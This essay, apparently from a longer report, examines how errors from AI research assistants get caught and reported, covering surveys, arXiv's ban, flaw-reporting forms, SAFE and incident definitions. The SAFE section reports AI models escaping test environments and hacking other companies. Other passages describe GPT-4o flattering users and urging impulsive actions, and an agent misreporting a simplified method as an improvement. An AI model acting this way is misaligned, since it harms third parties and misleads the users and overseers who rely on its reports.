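Other groups try to find weak points before an error occurs. Strand's *Error Tight* (2023) is a set of exercises in which a laboratory examines its own workflow for places where errors could enter. In the Cognitive Science Society's *Building better cockpits*, Strand describes how one researcher commonly runs the statistics and types the numbers into the paper. If that person forgets to exclude some trials, the mistake is published because nobody else could catch it. AI-written analyses often have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second person rarely reviews the code.

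When the psychologist Russell Poldrack's laboratory discussed Strand's tutorial, some members worried that a blame-free policy would make people careless. In *Reading 'Error Tight' by Julia Strand*, Poldrack (2022) answers that a laboratory should welcome early reports but treat repeated errors as a sign of a problem, possibly with consequences. The worry is more serious with AI tools, because "the model got it wrong" is an easy excuse. A log could address this by recording which checks the researcher ran. The group would then not blame a student for the model's wrong answer, but would notice if she had never tested the script.

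### The mistakes people admit to in a survey

The largest survey of such mistakes is *The Role of Human Fallibility in Psychological Research* by Kovacs, Hoekstra and Aczel (2021). They emailed 16,412 authors of psychology papers and analysed answers from 488 researchers about data-handling mistakes over the previous five years. Most (79%) said mistakes occurred in at most some of their team's projects, while the other 21% said they occurred in half or more.

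Respondents also described their team's most frequent and most serious mistakes and rated the consequences:

| Consequences | Most frequent mistake | Most serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Insignificant or minor | 69% | 31% |
| Moderate | 25% | 46% |
| Major or extreme | 6% | 22% |

The most frequent mistakes were ambiguous names for data (86 of 506 descriptions), confusion between versions of a file (62), and wrong processing or analysis (47). Among the most serious mistakes, wrong processing or analysis was the most common (32 of 280). Respondents blamed poor preparation or management for about 40% of the mistakes in each group, and personal difficulties such as inattention for 29% of the frequent mistakes and 37% of the serious ones.

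The mistakes usually led to lost time. Few respondents mentioned a wrong conclusion, and Kovacs and colleagues assume this is because the teams found the mistakes before publishing. If so, many of them were near misses, and the survey is one of the few collections of near misses in data work. Respondents took a median of six minutes to complete it.

Only about 5% of the people who received the email started the survey. Those with many mistakes to describe may have been more willing to answer, or less willing because of embarrassment, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates of rates for psychology as a whole. The survey also predates chatbots. AI tools may now prevent some of these mistakes, such as vague variable names, and introduce others.

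Researchers can only report mistakes they have noticed, and what they notice may depend on what they hoped to find. Rouder and colleagues repeat an argument by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould that scientists check their work harder when a result contradicts their beliefs than when it agrees with them. They will probably recheck an AI-written script that wrongly removes the expected effect, but may publish the result without rechecking if the script wrongly produces that effect. Reports of caught errors would then include too many that led to unwelcome results, and a developer who treated the reports as a representative sample would underestimate how often the model makes errors that please its users.

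### What admitting a published error costs

A scientist who finds a serious error in a published paper can ask the journal to retract it. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, studied whether a retraction damages the standing of the author's other work. They identified 667 retracted papers whose authors had no other retractions, along with 45,039 earlier papers by the same people. They matched these earlier papers with others from the same field and year that had been cited about equally often before the retraction, and compared how often the two groups were cited afterwards.

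When someone other than the authors exposed the problem that led to a retraction, citations to each of the authors' earlier papers fell by 4.7% in the first two years and by 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors reported the problem themselves, there was no statistically significant loss. The retracted paper itself lost more than 80% of its citations in the long run in either case.

The study by Lu and colleagues is the best evidence that scientists forgive colleagues who report their own errors, but it doesn't prove that reporting them causes the forgiveness. Authors reported their own errors in only 312 of the 1,423 retractions in the database, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that those errors may have been more innocent or easier to explain. An author who made up data has little reason to tell the journal, and would probably lose citations even after doing so.

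Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that citations to scientists' earlier work fell by about 10% after a retraction. The drop was larger for eminent scientists than for others if the cause was misconduct, but not if it was an honest mistake.

We can learn little about the doctoral student in the dilution case from either study. The researchers in Lu and colleagues' sample had an average of 26 earlier papers that could lose citations, and she may have none. She depends on a reference letter and a first job, which citation counts don't measure. Somebody else may expose a published error if its author stays silent, whereas the student's corrected error is unlikely to come out.

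Published corrections can also cause distress that citations don't reflect. *Opening the black box of article retractions* surveyed 97 researchers about retractions caused by errors in data management. Most found the experience extremely stressful, and most changed how they handled data afterwards. Catching an error early avoids this stress but may also remove the motivation to change how data is handled.

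### Losing confidence in private

In late 2017, a group of psychologists invited colleagues to state publicly that they no longer believed one of their own findings. Authors qualified if they had lost confidence in the main result because of a problem with the method or analysis and took responsibility for that problem. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) report that the project's website got about 4,700 page views and that the public response was overwhelmingly positive. Six statements arrived by July 2018, and seven more came after the organisers published a draft and reopened the call.

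In one case, a colleague who wanted to use a paper's open data for a workshop noticed a flaw in the statistical model. The authors spent a couple of days checking, found that their key effect was no longer significant, and asked the journal to retract the paper. In another statement, Strand described a programming error that had invalidated her findings. In a third, Richard Lucas admitted that he would never have looked for participants who misunderstood the instructions if the results had come out as he wanted. This is the selective checking that Gould described.

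Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and about 12% (some 38 people) described cases that would have met the project's strict criteria. That is about three times as many eligible people as responded to the public call. The loss of confidence was on the public record in only 17% of cases.

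Those who had kept quiet gave these reasons:

| Reason for not disclosing | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to disclose it | 25% |
| Unsure how to communicate it | 25% |
| Worried how others would see it | 24% |

Fear for one's reputation comes last, although respondents may have preferred to give more flattering reasons. If the ranking is roughly right, protecting reporters would solve only part of the problem. A form that accepted uncertain cases and included instructions on where to send them might bring in more reports than another promise of confidentiality. Uncertainty may be a smaller obstacle for a caught AI error, since the student could redo the dilution on paper to confirm the mistake. But she might be unsure whether the assistant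 had made it or had only answered a badly worded question.

The survey's respondents were recruited through social media and mailing lists, many of them for psychologists, so they don't represent scientists in general. The losses of confidence were also often more awkward to admit than a slip, since the most common cause, at 52%, was questionable research practices, such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked.

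### Paying people to find errors

The ERROR programme (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), based at the University of Bern, pays people to look for mistakes in published papers. It copies the "bug bounties" that software companies pay to people who find faults in their products. Malte Elson, one of its founders, said in Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* that "we cannot seriously rely on coincidental discovery of errors."

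The programme began in 2024 with highly cited psychology papers and plans about 100 reviews over four years. Reviewers check the code, statistics and citations. According to The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific errors* (2024), a reviewer can earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on the scale of the errors. The university has provided 250,000 francs. A hundred reviews at the maximum rate would cost 350,000 francs, excluding payments to authors, so the budget is enough only if most papers turn out to have no large errors.

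Authors have to agree to the review, and they are paid too. *The ERROR project*, the team's account on a statistics blog, explains that both sides get bonuses even when the reviewer finds only minor errors. When the post was written, the team had published four complete reviews, and one of the papers had a major error that affected a core conclusion. Four papers are too few to estimate an error rate, particularly when their authors volunteered. People who suspect a problem in their own paper, or can no longer find the data, have good reason to decline.

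Unlike payment for reporting AI near misses, the programme gives nobody a reason to produce errors on purpose, because these papers came out before anyone offered money for their mistakes. With the authors' consent, a university could likewise pay an outsider to check a sample of finished AI-assisted analyses, using the chat logs.

Outside review would be expensive, though. ERROR budgets an average of 2,500 francs per paper, while each report in Berlin takes 40 minutes of staff time. The Berlin form also lets people report a mistake the day they catch it, whereas an outside reviewer sees only mistakes that remain in the finished work, unless the logs are unusually complete.

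### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv is a website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computing section, announced on X that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. His examples were invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. After the ban, arXiv would accept their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue had accepted them first. FlowingData, a website about data and statistics, welcomed the penalty but complained that arXiv should have posted it on its own site, not only on X.

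Researchers may still use AI to draft, edit or analyse. A moderator has to find the evidence, a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later gave CERN Courier (2026) a somewhat milder account, saying that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, that the peer-review condition applies "in a number of cases", and that arXiv typically lifts it after three accepted papers. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints. It usually holds all co-authors responsible, but it would not suspend a collaboration of thousands because one member posted a bad paper.

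Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, supports arXiv's one-year ban. She told Times Higher Education (*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, 2026) that science has many rules but few ways to enforce them, and that arXiv is mainly targeting paper mills, businesses that sell fake or low-quality papers. Other scholars think a year is too harsh for a first offence.

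Reese Richardson of Northwestern University likes the aim but doubts that arXiv can carry it out. He cites an estimate that authors will post thousands of manuscripts with invented references on arXiv every year, each of which would need a decision and perhaps an appeal. If arXiv punished only a few, authors would have little reason to worry. His concern seems justified, since arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026. If 1.61% had an invalid reference, as Xu and colleagues found for conference papers in 2025, that would be about 480 cases that month. Not all would come from AI or meet arXiv's standard of proof, but volunteer moderators would still have to look at them.

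### More checking, less disclosure

arXiv's one-year ban applies to errors that remain when a paper is posted. An author who catches an invented reference before then faces no penalty, so the ban gives people a good reason to check. Looking up every reference takes about an hour, and losing access to arXiv for a year could badly hurt a young computer scientist. Holding all co-authors responsible may help even more, because it gives each of them a reason to read the whole paper.

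Authors will probably spend most of the extra checking on errors that arXiv can prove. They can run the reference list through software and delete the chatbot's remarks without ever testing the analysis script. A wrong result from a plausible script does more damage than a leftover chatbot remark, but it hardly ever gives arXiv incontrovertible evidence.

Authors may have reason not to disclose a mistake, especially once a paper is online. Suppose an author finds an invented reference in her preprint a week after posting it. She can upload a corrected version, but arXiv keeps the old one available, and a note explaining the change would point moderators to the evidence. Neither Dietterich's announcement nor Sigurðsson's remarks mention leniency for authors who report themselves, so she might reasonably replace the reference without comment and hope that nobody compares the versions. By contrast,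 Lu and colleagues' results suggest that journals' readers may treat authors who come forward better than those who get caught.

The effect on reports of errors caught before posting is harder to judge. Reporting such an error breaks no rule and could even show that a researcher checks AI output. But Dietterich reasoned that unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper", and colleagues may reason the same way about a laboratory that reports many AI errors. Researchers might also worry that reporting one invented reference would lead somebody to search their earlier preprints for others.

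The ban probably encourages both checks before posting and silence afterwards, though nobody has yet published data on either effect. arXiv could keep most of the deterrent and remove much of the reason for silence by exempting authors who correct an error before anyone else raises it. Pilots who report promptly to NASA already get a similar waiver. Paper mills would gain little from this, since they would have to find and report their own fabrications one at a time.

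### What journals ask about AI

Many journals now require authors to declare their use of AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends that journals ask authors whether they used AI and how. Elsevier's standard declaration has blanks for the tool's name and the reason for using it, followed by a statement that the authors reviewed the output and take responsibility for it. Authors are not asked in either case what the tool got wrong or how they noticed.

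If the student in the dilution case published her experiment, she could truthfully declare that she had used an assistant to calculate volumes and had reviewed the results, without mentioning the tenfold error or her colleague's question. These rules don't forbid her from describing both in the methods section, but an editor might well cut the passage as irrelevant to the finding.

Adding a question about caught errors to the declaration would be easy, but it would probably yield few reports. Authors fill in the form when they submit the paper, perhaps a year after the error, and projects that never reach a journal produce no declaration. The answer would also appear in print under the authors' names. Many authors already understate their use of AI, as Oxford University Press's survey showed, and they would have even less reason to volunteer its mistakes.

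## New channels for reporting AI flaws

A journal's AI declaration may disclose that an author used an assistant, but it won't inform the assistant's developer of what went wrong. The student in the dilution case could write to the developer or to one of several organisations that collect reports of AI failures. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 of these reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and built a new one, also called FLARE-AI, that can prepare a single report for many recipients.

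### Where a caught error could go

The survey covers forms from AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. Longpre and colleagues viewed them between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed. These eight show the range:

| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
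| OpenAI, content | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards, vulnerabilities | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No |

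Only three of the 12 forms allow anonymity (marked "yes" in the last column). Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms.

The dilution error fits few of these forms. In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to an incident, usually because an attacker exploits it. Nobody attacked the assistant, so the security forms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the wrong place to report the error. OpenAI has another form for complaints about content that breaks its policies or falls short of expectations. The student might use that one if her assistant was ChatGPT, but not anonymously. CERT and MITRE, two American organisations that coordinate work on security problems, mainly want reports of attacks and software weaknesses.

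The AI Vulnerability Database is probably the best match, despite its name. It catalogues failures of any company's AI and requires only six fields. However, the survey lists no process for passing the database's reports to developers, so the student could put the error on public record without the assistant's maker hearing of it.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could have the same flaw. Someone who wants every affected company to know has to contact each one. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that doing this for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

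### One form for many recipients

Before building their own form, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, incident databases, universities and companies that run bug bounties. People who file reports wanted a short form and warned that a long one would put others off, but the people who receive reports wanted more detail. Developers, for example, need to know which version of a model gave an answer and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

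FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both groups by requiring six fields and offering up to 30, most of which appear only if an earlier answer makes them relevant. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the form treats the case as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

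The student would answer no to all three questions, and her report would become a hazard report. This reasonably describes the assistant, which may give the same wrong volume again, but it leaves out what happened in her laboratory, where one person missed the error and another caught it. A flaw report describes an AI system, whereas a near-miss report describes what happened when people used one. If ten students copied the same wrong volume and a colleague caught the error each time, there would be one flaw and ten near misses.

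Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood a reporting system, and suggested software that recognises them. A tenth report adds little for someone fixing a flaw, but it may show someone studying near misses that a second laboratory caught the error with a better check. The software should therefore group similar reports and keep them all.

A developer would also want to reproduce the error, which is harder with a language model than with ordinary software because the same question can produce different answers. Suppose the assistant gives ten microlitres in one in 20 answers. A developer who asks the question ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing only correct answers, and might conclude that the student had misread the screen. The company may also have changed the model since then without telling users.

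A record of the original session would settle the matter, and developers asked for a way to find it, such as an automatically generated link. But such a link could expose the student's unpublished idea. FLARE-AI lets her create and download the report without storing it on the site's server, then choose who gets it. She still has to decide whether to include the conversation.

The form was a working demo when Zhu and colleagues announced it in July 2026. It could list everyone who should receive a report, but it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes FLARE-AI and CERT as possible parts of a wider American reporting system, after federal initiatives called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Such a system would help more with security flaws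 than with lab errors such as wrong dilutions.

Longpre and colleagues do not yet have evidence that FLARE-AI increases reporting. In their user studies, security researchers filed reports about real flaws they had already found, and this exposed confusing terms and missing options. But these participants look for flaws and already wanted to report them. A biologist who comes across an error in the middle of an experiment may give up much sooner. The consultation had no group for scientists who merely use AI in their work.

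The two groups also need different protection. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which summarises an earlier proposal from some of the same researchers, attributes unreported flaws partly to a lack of legal protection for independent testing. It recommends wording that developers could adopt to protect people who test their systems in good faith. That protection matters to someone who deliberately makes a model misbehave and might face legal action from its developer. The student used the assistant as intended, so she has more reason to worry about her supervisor than about the developer.

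### SAFE and the companies that run agents

Another proposed channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is for organisations. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other bodies, asked for comments on the plan in August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft it. The proposal came after OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Hugging Face was one of the victims.

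Members would have to report when an AI system enters another organisation's systems without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report "certain near misses", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would have to report an incident even if the agent's belief that it was in a simulation might explain it.

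A member would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data and four business days to send SAFE a confidential first report. A preliminary public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Members would also preserve the agent's prompts, actions and permissions. Justin Boitano of Nvidia, speaking to Axios, compared the software around an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

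Research agents could use the same kind of recorder. If an agent changed the wrong column in a data set, its log would record when it did so and which later steps used the column, so nobody would have to reconstruct this from memory. The log would be less useful for learning why a researcher became suspicious. For the dilution error, it would contain only the question and the wrong answer, because everything else happened on paper and in conversation.

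SAFE would not accept a report of the dilution error anyway, because its reportable events concern security. But some research errors could qualify. If an agent analysing clinical data tried to upload patients' records to an outside service and a filter stopped it, that might well be a reportable near miss, provided the hospital or university was a member.

The plan offers members no legal protection for what they disclose. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security teams often exchange information about attackers, which supports his optimism. But a report to SAFE may describe a company's own failure, and if a member publishes an account within 30 days, customers and their lawyers can read it. Nvidia also helped write the plan, so Soriano's impression is weak evidence of what other firms will do after an embarrassing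 incident.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once reported himself to NASA after misunderstanding a radio call and briefly entering controlled airspace without clearance. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he argues that he could be frank because NASA was a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the outcome. SAFE has no equivalent body, since participating organisations would run it and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". He also fears that its lessons could stay within the membership, and proposes keeping reports confidential but making lessons public by default.

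His second point is stronger than his first. RO-ILS, the American radiotherapy system, has a private host and has collected tens of thousands of reports, but a federal law makes those reports privileged. A public host would give SAFE more legitimacy, especially outside the countries where its founders do business, yet it would not stop a court from demanding a member's report. But if the lessons stay private, a laboratory that runs the same agent as a member company will learn nothing from the company's near miss.

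A reader on CircleID objected that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it, whereas an outside body would depend on AI companies to volunteer what happened on their own computers. The reader also doubted that lawmakers would grant those companies the limited immunity that pilots receive. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

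SAFE was still a proposal in September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invited comments on the draft. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that prompted the plan, were not members of the alliance when it published the draft. Without them, SAFE could miss many of the events it most needs to study.

Governments have done little to fill the gap. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It relied on public information up to August 2026, so it would have missed any confidential arrangements.

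### Whether the dilution error is an "AI incident"

Governments and databases also disagree about what they want people to report. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions. Applied to the dilution error, they give these results:

| Definition | What it requires | Dilution error included? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | No |
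| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Injury, death or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | No |
| AIAAIC Repository, "AI incident" | A public event, such as a disruption or crisis, that causes or could cause harm | No |
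| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Yes, as a near harm to property |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, could at least treat the case as a hazard, which its proposed reporting framework also covers. The public cannot yet submit reports through the framework, but some countries, including the Netherlands, use it to share information internally.

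The AI Incident Database is the only one in the table whose definition covers the dilution error, since the student nearly lost her cells and reagents. It accepts submissions from the public, but it mostly collects events that have appeared in the news, and journalists are unlikely to write about a protocol error that somebody corrected the next morning. The databases with the broadest definitions may therefore contain few of the ordinary near misses they would accept.

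If nobody had caught the error, the definitions would differ even more. Losing the plates would count as harm to property under the OECD's definition, but hardly as serious harm under the EU's. If the laboratory had then published a false claim about the drug, neither definition would clearly cover it, because neither lists damage to the scientific record as a harm. They would apply only later, such as if a doctor relied on the claim and injured a patient. A reporting system for research would have to list false findings as a harm in their own right.

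The narrow legal definitions make sense because they create duties for companies. The EU AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. These deadlines apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission has a separate reporting template for the most capable general-purpose models.

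California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of such an incident. An earlier version of the act referred to critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's deadline as 72 hours and the act's starting date as January 1, 2027. None of these rules requires users to report, so the student's report would be voluntary under all of them.

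Dixon and Frase, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, propose extending mandatory reporting to all AI incidents and near misses, regardless of severity. Supporters argue that small harms can add up to a serious one without any single case attracting attention, as might happen if the same dilution error recurred in hundreds of laboratories. The main objection is the burden on the people who would file the reports and the officials who would read them. Another is that many near misses may go unreported even when the law requires reporting. Canada has a legal duty to report near misses involving pathogens, but it brought in far fewer reports than the number of near misses that probably occurred.

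Developers also cannot find all such errors by themselves. Their monitors mostly screen conversations for harmful or forbidden content, and a calculation that is off by a factor of ten looks harmless. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. The share is probably much higher for plausible wrong answers, because often only the user knows what the answer should have been.

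### Sorting reports by cause or by harm

Some taxonomies sort AI incidents by cause. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy records the system's purpose, its technology and the technical reason it failed, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". A taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies problems by whether a person or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they arose before or after release.

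Other taxonomies sort by harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. MIT's second taxonomy divides risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

An analyst might code the dilution error and an invented reference that a co-author removed from a draft like this:

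| Taxonomy | Dilution error | Invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, by cause | AI, unintentional, after release | AI, unintentional, after release |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | Chat assistant, language model, cause unknown | Chat assistant, language model, cause unknown |
| CSET, by harm | Possible loss of property | Possible intangible harm |

The two errors have identical codes for cause, and thousands of other research errors would share them. These codes can separate a chatbot's mistake from a faulty face recognition system, which is useful in a database that covers every use of AI, but they barely distinguish one research error from another. Transfusion medicine's "technical, external" code has the same weakness. The codes for harm differ between the two errors, but they depend on how far the analyst imagines each error spreading.

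In newer, more detailed work on agents, Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan that traces an agent's failure to its training, its circumstances (such as the tools it could use), or an error in its reasoning, such as misreading a request. The framework would help a developer investigate the agent that replaced a method with a simpler one and called the change an improvement. But it requires logs and technical information that users rarely have. Longpre and colleagues heard a similar objection to a question on their draft form from academics they consulted, who pointed out that reporters often can't know whether training data or hidden instructions caused a flaw.

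These taxonomies also leave out other things the student knows, such as her task, which was to work out a volume from two concentrations. The "goal" in Goals, Methods, and Failures is the purpose of the whole system, so it would be the same for a dilution, a literature search and a statistical test. The OECD's framework includes the context of use, which is closer to the task, but a developer looking for errors in unit conversion would still have to read every description.

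The stage of the work is also missing. The wrong volume had been written into a protocol but not yet used on a plate. A harm taxonomy would record only that no harm had occurred, so it would give the same code to an error caught within a minute and one caught by a journal's last reviewer. The second error got past many more checks, and we can probably learn more from it.

The taxonomies also don't record which check succeeded. The closest item that Longpre and colleagues looked for on existing forms is "discovery method", which covers whether the reporter found the issue through testing, monitoring or some other route. A security researcher can answer that easily. In the dilution case, a useful answer would say that a read-through missed the error and a colleague's memory caught it, but the field has no place for the failed check. Transfusion services have recorded planned and unplanned recoveries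 since the 1990s, so this gap would be easy to close.

Any category can also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that under a taxonomy of methods written before today's language models existed, most incidents would now be classed as "other". Revising the taxonomy makes old and new reports harder to compare. Categories for the task, the stage and the check should stay useful longer, because laboratories will still calculate dilutions and ask colleagues to review protocols after they switch AI assistants.

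Researchers would not have to wait for everyone to agree on such categories. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions cause friction because legal duties depend on them, but that several taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. The AI Incident Database already hosts several taxonomies. FLARE-AI's code is open, and anyone who adopts it can add or replace categories. A group of universities could therefore add the three missing fields and still send developers a report that the developers' software can read.

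## What model developers can learn from reported errors

A report describes only one bad answer, even if the developer's software can read it. The developer still has to find the cause, change something, and check that later models don't repeat the error. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about how they handle user complaints to show where this process succeeds and fails, although none of their cases began with a scientist's near-miss report.

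### Testing new models on old mistakes

OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details, and tests new models on them. It has published results for four models released in 2026:

| New model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false; answers 18% less likely to contain an error |
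| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; answers contain an error 3% less often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors; repeats the flagged error significantly less often |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; repeats the flagged error significantly less often |

OpenAI announced the GPT-5.4 figures when it launched the model. The other figures come from OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

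OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the two figures for GPT-5.5 are so far apart because the model makes more claims per answer. Suppose a model makes ten claims per answer, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, so about 18.3% of its answers contain an error. If its successor makes 13 claims per answer, each with a 1.5% chance of being wrong, the share is 17.8%. Each claim is 25% less likely to be wrong, but an answer is only about 3% less likely to contain an error. The share of answers with an error matters more to a scientist who copies a whole protocol, since one wrong line can spoil the experiment.

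Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that these tests also favour new models somewhat. If two models are equally accurate but have different weaknesses, the newer one will look better on a test made of questions the older one got wrong, and a test made from the newer model's failures would reverse the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the flagged conversations are unusually prone to error, so error rates on them should be much higher than in ordinary use.

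GPT-5.6 was much better at avoiding the errors users had flagged than at avoiding errors in general. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The flagged errors may have been peculiar to older models, or OpenAI may have trained the new model to avoid them. Either way, a developer that counted only repeats of reported errors would have overestimated its progress.

### Ratings that rewarded flattery

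In April 2025, user feedback helped make GPT-4o worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

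A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer. The student in the dilution case might well have given one to the calculation that made her treatment ten times too strong, because it was neatly laid out and she noticed nothing wrong that evening. Training on many such ratings would encourage neat calculations whether or not they were correct. A near-miss report is better evidence because its author knows that the answer was wrong and can usually explain why.

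OpenAI also launched the update despite a warning from some expert testers that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. It went ahead because the automated evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and no launch test measured flattery. It completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday, usage data and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It has since promised to let doubts like the testers' block a launch even when test results look good.

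### Complaints without a common cause

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. They were right, and the cause was three separate faults in the systems that run Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes them: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

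The complaints were hard to interpret because they didn't point to one cause. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problems at first looked like normal variation in performance. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of the company's account, explains that complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with its recent changes.

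Anthropic's evaluations also missed the decline. Its engineers could not simply read the affected conversations, because privacy controls limited their access to chats that users had not submitted as feedback, according to the account quoted in Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had countermeasures in place for all three faults by September 12, more than a month after the decline began.

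Similar problems affected mainly Claude Code users in spring 2026. Anthropic traced them to three changes, which each affected different users at different times. It began investigating reports in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its employees' own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. It reversed the last of the three changes on April 20. According to ice-ice-bear (2026), a personal blog, Anthropic then promised to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code.

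The blog also describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files. These contained 234,000 tool calls, the steps in which an agent runs a command or opens a file. According to the blog, audits like hers helped force a response. Records on that scale are much harder to dismiss than a post saying that Claude has got worse. Few biologists would do this much work for a developer, but a laboratory that keeps its logs could contribute them to someone else's analysis.

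In both cases, two people using the same model on the same day could get answers of different quality. Reports should therefore include the time as well as the model and the product, so that the developer can compare the complaints with when it made changes and how widely they applied.

### Turning one report into an evaluation

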